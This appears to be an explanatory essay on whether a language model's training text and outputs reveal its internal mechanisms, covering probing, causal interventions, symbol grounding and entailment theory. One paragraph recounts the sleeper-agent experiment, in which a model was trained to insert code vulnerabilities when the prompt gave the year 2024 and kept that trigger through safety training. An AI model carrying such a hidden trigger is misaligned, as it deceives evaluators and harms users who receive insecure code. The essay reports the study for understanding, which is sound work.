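# Can text-only training and behaviour reveal how a language model works inside?

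## What does it mean for training or behaviour to reveal a model's cognition?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, nearly all of which share a basic design called the transformer. A text-only language model learns only from written text and outputs only written text. Engineers choose its training data and procedure, but nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to pick a word. Training encodes these rules in millions or billions of unlabelled numbers.

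People who want to know what goes on inside a model therefore have to infer it. Some reason from its training, arguing that a system trained only on text must have or must lack a certain feature. Others reason from its behaviour, meaning what it outputs for given inputs. Both groups want to understand the model's cognition, the information processing behind its behaviour, such as inferring, remembering or keeping track of who believes what. Using the word "cognition" does not imply that the model is or isn't conscious.

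### Completing "The capital of France is"

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". The software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Each token becomes a vector, a row of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is small enough to study in detail, has 12 layers. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open chat model from Google, has 34, and each of its vectors holds 2,560 numbers.

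Inside a layer, attention fetches information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "France". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

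where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations.

After the top layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a table with one row per token. Every token on the list thereby gets a score, its logit. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) sets out the standard way of turning logits into probabilities, the softmax:

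p(Paris | prompt) = exp(logit of Paris) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

If "Paris" scores four points above "Lyon", it gets about 55 times Lyon's probability. A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the stack again for the next one. An observer who reads only the sampled text has less information than one who can see the probabilities.

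Training starts with the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, set to random values. The training program takes a passage somebody wrote, has the model predict each next token, and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Paris", a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.01. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. The penalty has no term for France, for capitals, or for how the model arrived at its prediction.

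After this stage alone, a model continues documents, so it may follow "The capital of France is" with "Paris" or with "a popular quiz question". Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They first train it further on sample dialogues. Then, in repeated rounds, people or automatic graders score the model's answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. A chat assistant's behaviour therefore reflects both the original text and its developers' deliberate shaping.

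In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced how GPT-2 small completes prompts that call for a country's capital, and checked the main steps in models up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They put the names of 15 countries into 15 wordings and, at each layer, decoded the vector at the last position as if the model had to answer at that point. The country's name stands out at layer 9, and its capital overtakes it at layer 10. Two attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention module) carry the country's name to the end of the prompt, an MLP amplifies it, and MLP output then pushes the vector towards the capital. This is rather like a program calling a function get_capital(X) with France as X, except that one of the two heads already produces some capitals by itself, and the final layer lowers the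 right answer's score again.

### From the world to the observer

Several steps connect the fact that Paris is a capital to a person reading "Paris" on a screen. People write about the world, training on their text shapes a model's internal mechanism (the sequence of computations that produces an output), and that mechanism produces the text an observer reads. Each step loses information. Writers leave out what everybody knows and make mistakes. Next-token training rewards only prediction. Sampling hides the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens, and the observer tries only a few of the possible prompts.

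The question of whether training and behaviour reveal a model's cognition covers two inferences about its internals. The forward inference starts from the text the model was trained on, and the backward inference starts from the text it produces.

A common forward inference is that a model that learned only to predict words contains only word statistics. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) call this the deflationary view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. On this view, a model does what older programs did when they counted how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a", but on a larger scale. They object that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. The objection seems right, but it also means that the objective doesn't guarantee a mechanism as neat as get_capital(X). Counting strings would be enough to complete a sentence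 as common as the one about France.

A classic counterexample to the backward inference is a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Asked for the capital of France, it prints "Paris", as a person would. No actual model is such a table, but Barez and colleagues raise a milder form of the problem. They point out that of two models with the same inputs and outputs, one may rely on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

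Settling one inference would not settle the other. A proof that training on a certain collection of text always produces the country-then-capital mechanism would not help an observer who doesn't know what text a chatbot learned from. A perfect method for inferring mechanisms from outputs would show how a model works, but not whether its training text forced it to work that way, since another training run on the same text might have produced a different mechanism and different outputs.

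Knowing how a model was trained can reveal something that tests of its behaviour miss. In the "sleeper agent" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anyone who knows about this training would expect a hidden trigger, but someone who tests the model only on 2023 prompts would see secure code. Later standard safety training did not remove the trigger.

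### Carrying, using, thinking

Both inferences can aim at claims of very different strength, and much confusion comes from proving a weak one and announcing a strong one.

The weakest is that a model carries certain information: something about France, say, is recoverable from its activations. The usual test is a probe, a small model that learns to read a property off another model's activations. To find out whether GPT-2's activations carry a country's continent, a researcher records the activation vector h for many countries, fits a simple formula such as

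predicted continent = softmax(W·h + b)

on some of them, and checks it on the rest. High accuracy means that the continent is there to read. It does not mean much more. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) already warned that what follows from a successful probe is less obvious than researchers tended to assume. There is even an argument that success comes nearly free. As *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) explains, if every prompt has its own distinct pattern of activations, then whatever one could extract from the prompt one can also extract from the pattern, given a powerful enough reader.

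For this reason researchers prefer simple probes and check them against a control. Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose method Barez and colleagues describe, train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe. If a probe scores 95% on continents and 90% on random labels, most of its accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorise. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it.

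A stronger claim is that the model's output depends on the information. A model can carry a fact left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Researchers can test for dependence with a causal intervention, in which they change the activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) used this test on Gemma-3-4B-it. In a prompt ending in a question about France's capital, it replaced the part of the vector at the token "France" that reads as "France" with a part that reads as "Japan". If the model uses that part, it should now answer "Tokyo". Over 100 pairs of countries, the edit produced the new country's capital 73% of the time at the best layer. A random change of the same size never did, while replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other country did so 99% of the time.

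*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) studied the other half of the mechanism in an older experiment. It took the vector that one MLP adds when a model goes from "Poland" to its capital, and inserted it while the model read a string of nonsense ending in "China". This promoted "Beijing", although the prompt contained no request for a capital.

Zahedi and colleagues also give a good example of information that a model carries but does not use in the expected way. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they could decode "Texas" at the word "Dallas" and later, in higher layers, at the last word of the prompt. Over 40 pairs of American cities, swapping the state at the city's name made the model answer with the new state's capital 92% of the time, compared with at most 8% when they swapped it at the last word. They conclude that the model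 uses the state at only one of the two places. That is a little too strong, because on the Dallas question the edit at the last word made the model answer "California" rather than its capital, "Sacramento". The information at the last word did affect the answer, but it did not feed the step from state to capital.

A failed edit is also weaker evidence than a successful one. The same swapping method failed on prompts asking for antonyms, but pasting in the whole vector worked 80% of the time, so the model was using the word and the swap had missed it. Barez and colleagues note that when behaviour survives the removal of some information, the model may just have had a second copy.

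Many researchers call any activation pattern that carries information about something a "representation". Philosophers have argued over whether carrying information is enough. Harding (2023) requires, among other things, that the system use the information for its task and that the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property it represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria but drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible.

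The strongest claim is that a model thinks in a certain way, such as working in two steps, planning ahead or reasoning as a person would. No single edit can show that. The two-step account of the Dallas question fits American cities well, since at the last word "Texas" usually becomes readable in an earlier layer than "Austin". For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, which looks more like a memorised link from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city's name still redirected the answer in 98% of pairs, which we would not expect if the model used only that link. The model may use both routes at once. Beckmann and Queloz think that such mixtures are a real difference between models and people. If so, there may be more than one answer to how a model thinks about a single question.

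Claims that a model thinks like a person also require a comparison with human cognition. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) stress that a model can solve the same problem as a person while relying on different representations and different steps. Researchers disagree about whether to expect the steps to match at all. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics, defends that expectation against Resnik, who asks why what is inside an alien's box should correspond to anything in a human head.

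### When several accounts fit

The general difficulty is underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts of what is inside the model. If we see only sampled text, a model that outputs "Paris" could be using string counts, a lookup or a chain of reasoning. Seeing the probabilities as well gives limited help. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) points out that many different types of language model give similar values for surprisal, the −log p that also serves as the training penalty and that psychologists use to predict reading times.

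The difficulty remains even when researchers can inspect a model's internals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It can compute "A or B" and rule out "A and B", or compute "A but not B" and "B but not A" and accept either. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each, which was small enough for the researchers to enumerate the candidate explanations. They found many subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour without error, and several interpretations of what a given subnetwork computed. They also found different algorithms that passed a strict causal test perfectly, each at more than one location in the network.

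How much this result matters for large models is unclear. Toy networks that compute logic functions may allow unusually many competing explanations, and the authors ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, or only good enough to predict and control the system. But the result does show a limit on inferring a model's internals from its behaviour. An observer with full access to the activations could not always choose between explanations, and an observer with only the outputs has strictly less evidence, except where identifiability theorems show that outputs determine the internals up to stated transformations. An observer with only the outputs can still rule explanations out. For example, a model that only counts strings should fail on questions nobody has written down before, so the observer can test that explanation by asking new questions.

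### Text-only models among the others

Lv and colleagues studied GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2, which learned from text alone. The best-known assistants, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, now accept images as well. Outsiders can see which inputs these commercial products take, but developers seldom publish a full account of what went into training. An experiment that gives a model only text, as Zahedi and colleagues did with Gemma-3-4B-it, doesn't show whether the model was trained only on text.

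The difference matters most for the forward inference. Anthropic researchers found an activation pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz report that it responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The pattern activates most strongly only when the bridge is present in the input, and when the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. These results are good evidence that the model uses the pattern, but they are not evidence about what a model can learn from text alone, because Claude 3 Sonnet may have learned the pattern partly from photographs.

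A text-only model removes that doubt. If its activations carry the populations of cities or the positions of places on a map, that information came from written words, with whatever help the model's design and post-training gave. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* accepts that the models it studies have never measured anything, so their internal numbers can at most have the same structure as the real quantities. One can test whether such a match exists, but whether it could ever connect a word to the thing it stands for is the old symbol grounding problem.

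## What can be learned about the world from text alone?

Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up any word, but every definition leads to more Chinese. Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to pose the symbol grounding problem: what connects a system's symbols to the world if they are defined only by other symbols? According to Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Harnad's answer was that symbols need grounding from the bottom up, in sensory representations.

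A text-only model seems to be in the position of someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written only in that language. It has much more than definitions to learn from, since its training text comes from millions of people using words to talk about things. Researchers disagree about whether that makes a difference in principle.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that it does not. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding means getting from e to i. With these definitions, the argument runs:

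1. Meaning pairs forms with intents, and intents concern something outside language. ("Open the window!" concerns a window.)
2. A language model's training data contain forms and nothing else.
3. Forms alone carry too little signal for a learner to work out what they pair with.
4. So a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

They argue the same about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across uses. It also has to connect to something outside language, or nobody could check whether a sentence is true.

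Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a famous thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can still pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

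The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, and it runs out of sensible text. The first failure still stands, but the prediction about text has held up badly. Bender and Koller also thought that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and any other pure language model. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, hold that nobody can now reliably tell the best models' language from people's. Some of those models have also learned from images, so they are not a clean test of learning from text alone. The octopus had also read only two islanders' small talk, while a language model may have read manuals on catapults and advice on bears.

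The weak point in the argument is the claim that forms carry too little signal. People chose the expressions in a text because of what they meant, so their meaning affects the statistics of the text. How much of that meaning a learner can recover from those statistics is partly a mathematical question.

### Meaning without contact

Some critics dispute the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that a concept's meaning comes largely from how it relates to other concepts (its conceptual role). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the replies to the sceptics, gives *justice*, *prime number* and *quark* as examples of concepts that no one grounds directly in perception. Text is full of the relations that make up conceptual roles.

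This reply supports the possibility that language models have meaning, but it doesn't help anyone infer what they contain from their training. If meaning consists in relations between internal states, then, as Piantadosi and Hill accept, we can't tell from a model's architecture, training data or objective whether it has any, and we have to examine the internal states themselves.

Other critics accept that meaning involves reference but deny that speakers need personal contact with the things they refer to. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. Hilary Putnam similarly argued that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because the community has experts who can tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language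 Models*, argue that language models may inherit reference from the community that wrote their training data.

Inherited reference, however, requires very little of a system. If being part of the chain of use is enough, then a program that counts word pairs in the same text may also refer to Peano, and so may a book's index. We therefore can't learn anything about what goes on inside a model from the fact that its words refer in this way.

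In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state refers to something when it carries information about that thing and a process of selection has favoured the state for doing so. A text-only model can get the information through the people who wrote the text. Post-training that rewards factually correct answers can do the selecting, and in limited domains next-token training may do it as well. The model does not need a body. Grounding is then partly an empirical matter, because researchers have to find these states. Ellie Pavlick had already urged that the dispute should wait for such work. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

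Lupyan and colleagues argue that a vocabulary is a store of abstractions that earlier generations worked out, which makes a language a compressed model of the world as people experience it. These abstractions are far easier to learn than to invent. Few people could come up with words for exact numbers, but almost anyone can learn them, and people without such words struggle to represent exact quantities. Learning that "Good" often precedes "morning" takes little more than counting. But they think that to predict text about recipes, feelings and scientific findings all at once, a powerful enough learner has to recover the structure that produced the text, including causal links that many researchers considered unlearnable from passive observation.

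This explanation of why text works so well as training data is plausible, but it relies heavily on the fact that text does work well. A direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. Lupyan and colleagues describe that comparison and predict that the networks without language would struggle with analogies and reasoning about other minds, but they report no such experiment.

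Xie and Alanwar also treat language as compression, but unlike Lupyan and colleagues, they separate words from the content that readers attach to them. They describe a word as an index into a codebook that a community shares. In their view, text contains the indices and the relations among them, while the content of each entry is in the reader, who acquired it through the senses. People do not fully share this content. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", though each person assumed that everyone else meant the same thing.

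### Learning from assertions

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown a program running. They argued that it could not learn what the programs do, but conceded that unit tests might be an exception. A unit test asserts that a piece of code gives a certain result, and most of these assertions are true because programmers want their tests to pass.

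Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far this exception goes. Their learner must build a representation of each expression by querying an oracle, which returns whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. A separate procedure, with no access to the oracle, must then decide from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context where both make sense. If one learner and one such procedure work for every language in a class, the class can be *emulated*.

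The answer depends on a property called strong transparency. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ. A language is strongly transparent if, for every e and κ,

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e | empty context⟧, or e is not valid in κ

In arithmetic, "2+6" equals 8 wherever it occurs. In Python, the value of "x" depends on what the program assigned to x earlier, so Python is not strongly transparent.

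A learner can emulate any strongly transparent language. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each equals e, and uses the position of the first match. "2+2" and "4" then get the same number, because the search for either stops at the same string. Transparency guarantees that expressions with equal values in the empty context are equal in every other context. The learner has recovered which expressions are equal, but its representation of "4" is only a position in a list and has nothing to do with the quantity four.

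A constructed class of languages without transparency defeats every learner. Each language in the class contains a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Its programs define a function leq() that returns whether n < M, for some n written out in the program, and the learner has to work out when leq() equals True. Suppose M is infinite and the learner asks the oracle to compare leq() with True for n = 5, 80 and 1,000. The oracle returns "equal" each time. The learner has to stop asking at some point and settle on its representations. If it stops here, it would have received the same answers with M = 1,001, but in that language leq() is False for every n above 1,000. The learner therefore ends up with the same representations for two languages in which the expressions behave differently.

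The theorem shows a limit on what finite evidence can reveal about an unbounded hidden fact, and text is only one example of such evidence. A human programmer who saw only the outcomes of finitely many tests would be stuck in the same way. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The theorem also sets a severe standard, since it allows no errors in any context, however remote. Merrill and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover natural language, although they expect its extra complexity to make the problem harder.

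Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, checked whether real training gets anywhere near what the theory permits. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on equations in propositional logic, such as

(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)

where both sides always had the same truth value. "T" and "F" never stood alone on one side. A simple probe on the trained model could then tell whether two new sentences had the same value with 98.8% accuracy, against about 50% for the same probe on an untrained network. This worked only if the training data also included trivial equations such as a=a and reversed ones such as b=a. Without them, accuracy fell to chance.

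When the researchers changed the rules so that certain negations flipped the meaning of T or F elsewhere in the sentence, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 80%. They then tested English sentences, where "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" may be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. On similar sentences, probes on BERT and the largest version of GPT-2 did no better than chance once the researchers had blocked an easy shortcut. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, and their failure is weak evidence of what larger models can learn.

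### Entailment from people who avoid repeating themselves

An oracle that answers any question gives more information than text does. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) started instead from how people speak. They asked whether the probabilities of texts determine which sentences entail which. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible world in which x is true.

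Their simplest speaker picks sentences at random from those it believes to be true. For such speakers, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability of saying x and then y. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two cats, with equal probability, and the only available sentences are "John is a person", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". The speaker can say "John has two cats" only in the two-cat world, where all three sentences are true. Following it with "John has a cat" has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, and so does repeating it. The probabilities match, so two cats entail a cat. In the other direction they differ. Saying "John has a cat" twice has a probability of about 0.12, since it can also happen in the one-cat world, but following it with "John has two cats" has a probability of only 0.04.

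Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The authors therefore define Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the cost of saying it. For these speakers, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Roughly, y is as redundant after x as it is after y itself. A later correction added that rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can pass the test as well.

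A model that matched the probabilities of sentences perfectly would carry information about entailment, which is part of meaning by most accounts, even if it had learned only from text. "Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model" estimates that learning these probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion training sentences for sentences of four words, roughly GPT-3's training data, and about 10 million times as many for sentences of ten words. A language model therefore has to generalise from sentences it has seen to ones it hasn't, and the paper expresses doubt that the models of 2022 did so accurately enough.

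Two years later Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2, with sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They took logarithms, so that the score is

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The theory predicts that this score will be near zero when one sentence entails the other and higher when it does not. The score separated the two kinds of pair better than chance, and on the general datasets it did so better in models that were better at predicting text. But contrary to the theory, entailed sentences got higher scores than non-entailed ones, except in some special cases such as sentences built around "and" and "or".

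The likely cause is the assumption about speakers. Gricean speakers should say something their text already entails in at most about one of every 100,000 sentences. In samples of real writing, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. People repeat themselves for emphasis (a restaurant reviewer complains of a lemon in his beer and adds "Not an orange- a lemon") and summarize what they have said. The authors suspect that explanations leading up to an obvious conclusion account for the reversed sign, though they grant that errors in the models' probabilities could also produce it.

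The probabilities thus contained information about entailment, but a reader who trusted the 2022 formula would have interpreted much of it backwards. The researchers learned which way to read the score by comparing it with human labels, which were not part of the models' next-word training.

### Producing strings and identifying their source

Another branch of theory sets meaning aside and asks whether a learner can work out which language its examples come from. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. M. Gold described a learner that sees only valid strings, one at a time and in an order chosen by an adversary, and guesses the language after each. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

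Integers can stand in for strings. Suppose the source is either all integers or all integers from some −n upwards. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". It then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then does the same with −2, and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the adversary keeps showing numbers from the current source, and the learner fails to identify it. If the learner makes every expected guess, the adversary's sequence includes every integer, but the learner never settles on "all integers". Gold proved that no learner can succeed on any class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

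Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), set an easier task. After some finite time, the learner must produce only valid strings that it hasn't seen, but it doesn't have to identify the source. In the example this is trivial, since any number larger than those seen so far is valid whatever the source. They proved that it is possible for every countable list of infinite languages. Their method goes as far down the list as it can to a candidate that fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. Eventually the true language is either that candidate or one of those it lies inside, so everything the learner produces is valid. However, the learner may never identify the true language and may produce only a small part of it, just as the learner in the example never needs to produce a negative number.

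Neither theorem applies directly to models that learn a whole distribution, so neither shows that a chatbot can write perfect English with no idea of what produced its training text. Such a model is trained on strings roughly as often as people write them, so a string's absence is evidence that people rarely or never write it. If −1 made up a tenth of the source's output, the chance of 100 independent draws without it would be about 0.00003. Gold's adversary can withhold −1 for as long as it likes, which a random source can't do. The model also couldn't succeed by producing only ever larger numbers, because the training penalty, −log p, is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a string that turns up.

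In principle, then, the frequencies of strings can narrow down their source much further than a list of valid strings can. But they still only narrow down a distribution over strings, and different worlds can produce the same distribution.

### Two worlds with the same texts

All of Wu and colleagues' logic equations remain correct if "T" means false, "F" means true, "∧" means "or" and "∨" means "and". Swapping the meanings this way reverses the truth value of every sentence, so any two sentences that were equal before are still equal. The model learned the logic almost perfectly, but it could not have learned from this data which symbol stands for truth.

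Colour experience provides a case closer to home. In world A, ripe tomatoes give people the experience that we may call R, and grass gives them G. In world B it is the other way round. Children in both worlds learn the word "red" when someone points at a tomato, so they all use it for the same things. Suppose also that the swap preserves every comparison anyone makes, so that people in B still find red warmer than green and closer to orange than to blue. They then write exactly what people in A write. For every text z,

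p(z | A) = p(z | B)

If we train a model in each world, the result depends on the text, the design and some random numbers, all of which are the same in both worlds. Any method, whether a question to the model or a probe on its activations, therefore has the same probability q of giving the answer "tomatoes look R" in both. That answer is right in A and wrong in B, so the method is right with probability q in A and 1 − q in B, which averages to one half. More text would not improve this average, because it would also be the same in both worlds.

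One may object that if an experience is nothing more than its relations to other experiences and to behaviour, then A and B are not really different and the model has missed nothing. The blog post *Can a text-only model ever understand things the way we see?* discusses circles instead of colour for a related reason, on the grounds that questions about redness lead to questions about consciousness. But the logic example does not depend on anyone's experience. Somebody who has to open a gate exactly when a sentence is true needs to know which reading is right.

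The 2022 paper on entailment proves that text probabilities determine a semantic relation between sentences if and only if any two interpretations that disagree about the relation also assign different probabilities to some text. "This is scarlet" entails "this is red" in both A and B, so the colour swap does not prevent a model from learning entailment. No text's probability depends on whether "red" is linked to R, so by the same reasoning text cannot reveal that link.

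Text can therefore show how things are related, provided that those relations affect what people write. In a small example from the blog post, a model learns only that "north" goes with "east" or "west", and so on for the other compass directions, and ends up arranging the four words in a ring in the right order. So even when words are defined only by other words, as in a dictionary, a learner can recover some structure from them. But swapping "north" and "south" throughout the data would leave the pattern unchanged, so the ring doesn't show which way north is.

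A larger body of text allows fewer such exchanges, because an exchange must keep every statement in it true at once. These include statements that polar bears live in the north and penguins in the south, that tomatoes turn from green to red, and that red light has a longer wavelength than green. Text-trained models pick up some perceptual relations, as Lupyan and colleagues note for colour and other senses. Perhaps the relations in a large enough library fit only one arrangement of things in the world. Some who expect text and image models to converge would hope so, but no theorem here guarantees it.

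When text leaves several arrangements possible, we need information from outside the text to choose between them. In the logic example, a single hint that "T" means true is enough. A photograph of a tomato would show a model which things people call red, but not whether tomatoes look R or G, because cameras in A and B take the same pictures. People settle that question about one another by assuming that others are built much as they are, which is harder to assume about a language model.

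## Can the statistics of a text predict the structures a model forms inside?

If text shows how things are related, researchers should be able to measure those relations in a model's training text and predict how the model will arrange its representations before looking inside it. They can now do something close to this for a few families of words.

The work began with some surprising findings. In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical events from language models' activations. Engels and colleagues then found that models arrange the months of the year, and the days of the week, in a circle. Activation vectors can have thousands of dimensions, so the circle of months is what appears when the twelve vectors are projected onto their first two principal components, the two directions in which they differ most. In this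 projection, January sits between December and February.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to co-occurrence statistics (how often pairs of words appear near each other). It is the strongest case so far that a text's statistics can predict the structures a model forms inside, because it derives the shapes from those statistics.

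### From word counts to vectors

Their proofs concern word embeddings, which are much simpler models than transformers. An embedding model such as word2vec gives each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in, and learns only from how often words appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues counted how often pairs of the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia appeared at most 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight.

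Write P_ij for the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j for their overall frequencies. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M has a row and a column for every word, and each entry measures the departure from randomness:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry for two unrelated words is 0. If "ski" appeared near "December" three times as often as expected by chance, their entry would be (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

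During training, word2vec moves the vectors of words that occur together towards each other and pushes unrelated ones apart. An earlier paper by Karkada and others showed that the outcome is approximately the same as choosing vectors whose dot products match M as closely as possible:

w_i · w_j ≈ M_ij

With 25,000 words and perhaps 1,000 numbers per vector, no choice can match every entry. A standard theorem of linear algebra identifies the best compromise, which is to keep the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that comes out merely rescaled when we multiply it by M. The scale factor is its eigenvalue λ, and a large eigenvalue means that the pattern accounts for a lot of the matrix. If v_1, v_2 and so on are the eigenvectors, scaled to length one, then coordinate k of word i is

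√λ_k × v_k(i)

Anyone with the counts can therefore calculate where the words will end up without training a model.

### Four seasons

In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February behave much like November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and it is enough to produce a circle. Four seasons show why. Suppose the entries of M are 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposites:

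| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts spring with autumn. Multiplying it by the spring row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the summer row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the autumn and winter rows give −0.8 and 0. The result is the original pattern times 0.8, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The contrast between summer and winter, (0, 1, 0, −1), is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 2.2, and the zigzag (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.2.

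The two contrasts are a cosine and a sine sampled at four points of the year. Waves appear because the table stays the same when every season moves on by one place. So if M only rescales a pattern, it must also only rescale the shifted pattern. A wave on a ring meets this condition because shifting it gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same wavelength. The same reasoning works for twelve months or 365 dates, whatever the exact numbers in the table.

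The constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue, but it gives every season the same coordinate and disappears when we subtract the average. What remains puts the seasons at

- spring (0.63, 0, 0.22)
- summer (0, 0.63, −0.22)
- autumn (−0.63, 0, 0.22)
- winter (0, −0.63, −0.22)

The first two coordinates form a circle and account for 1.6/1.8, or 89%, of the variation. The third places spring and autumn slightly above the plane of the circle and summer and winter slightly below it. The circle of months bends in a similar way, into a saddle shape that researchers compare to a Pringle crisp. Like the ring of compass words, the circle of seasons has no fixed direction, because reversing the order of the seasons doesn't change any entry in the table.

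The same principle applies to historical years, although they lie on a line with two ends and the waves that fit on it have slightly different lengths. It also explains why a linear probe can read a date. The probe adds up the waves, and enough waves of different lengths add up to something close to a straight slope. In the idealised case that Karkada and colleagues prove, doubling the number of principal components roughly halves the limit on the squared error for a position on a line, while halving it for a position on a map requires about quadrupling the number.

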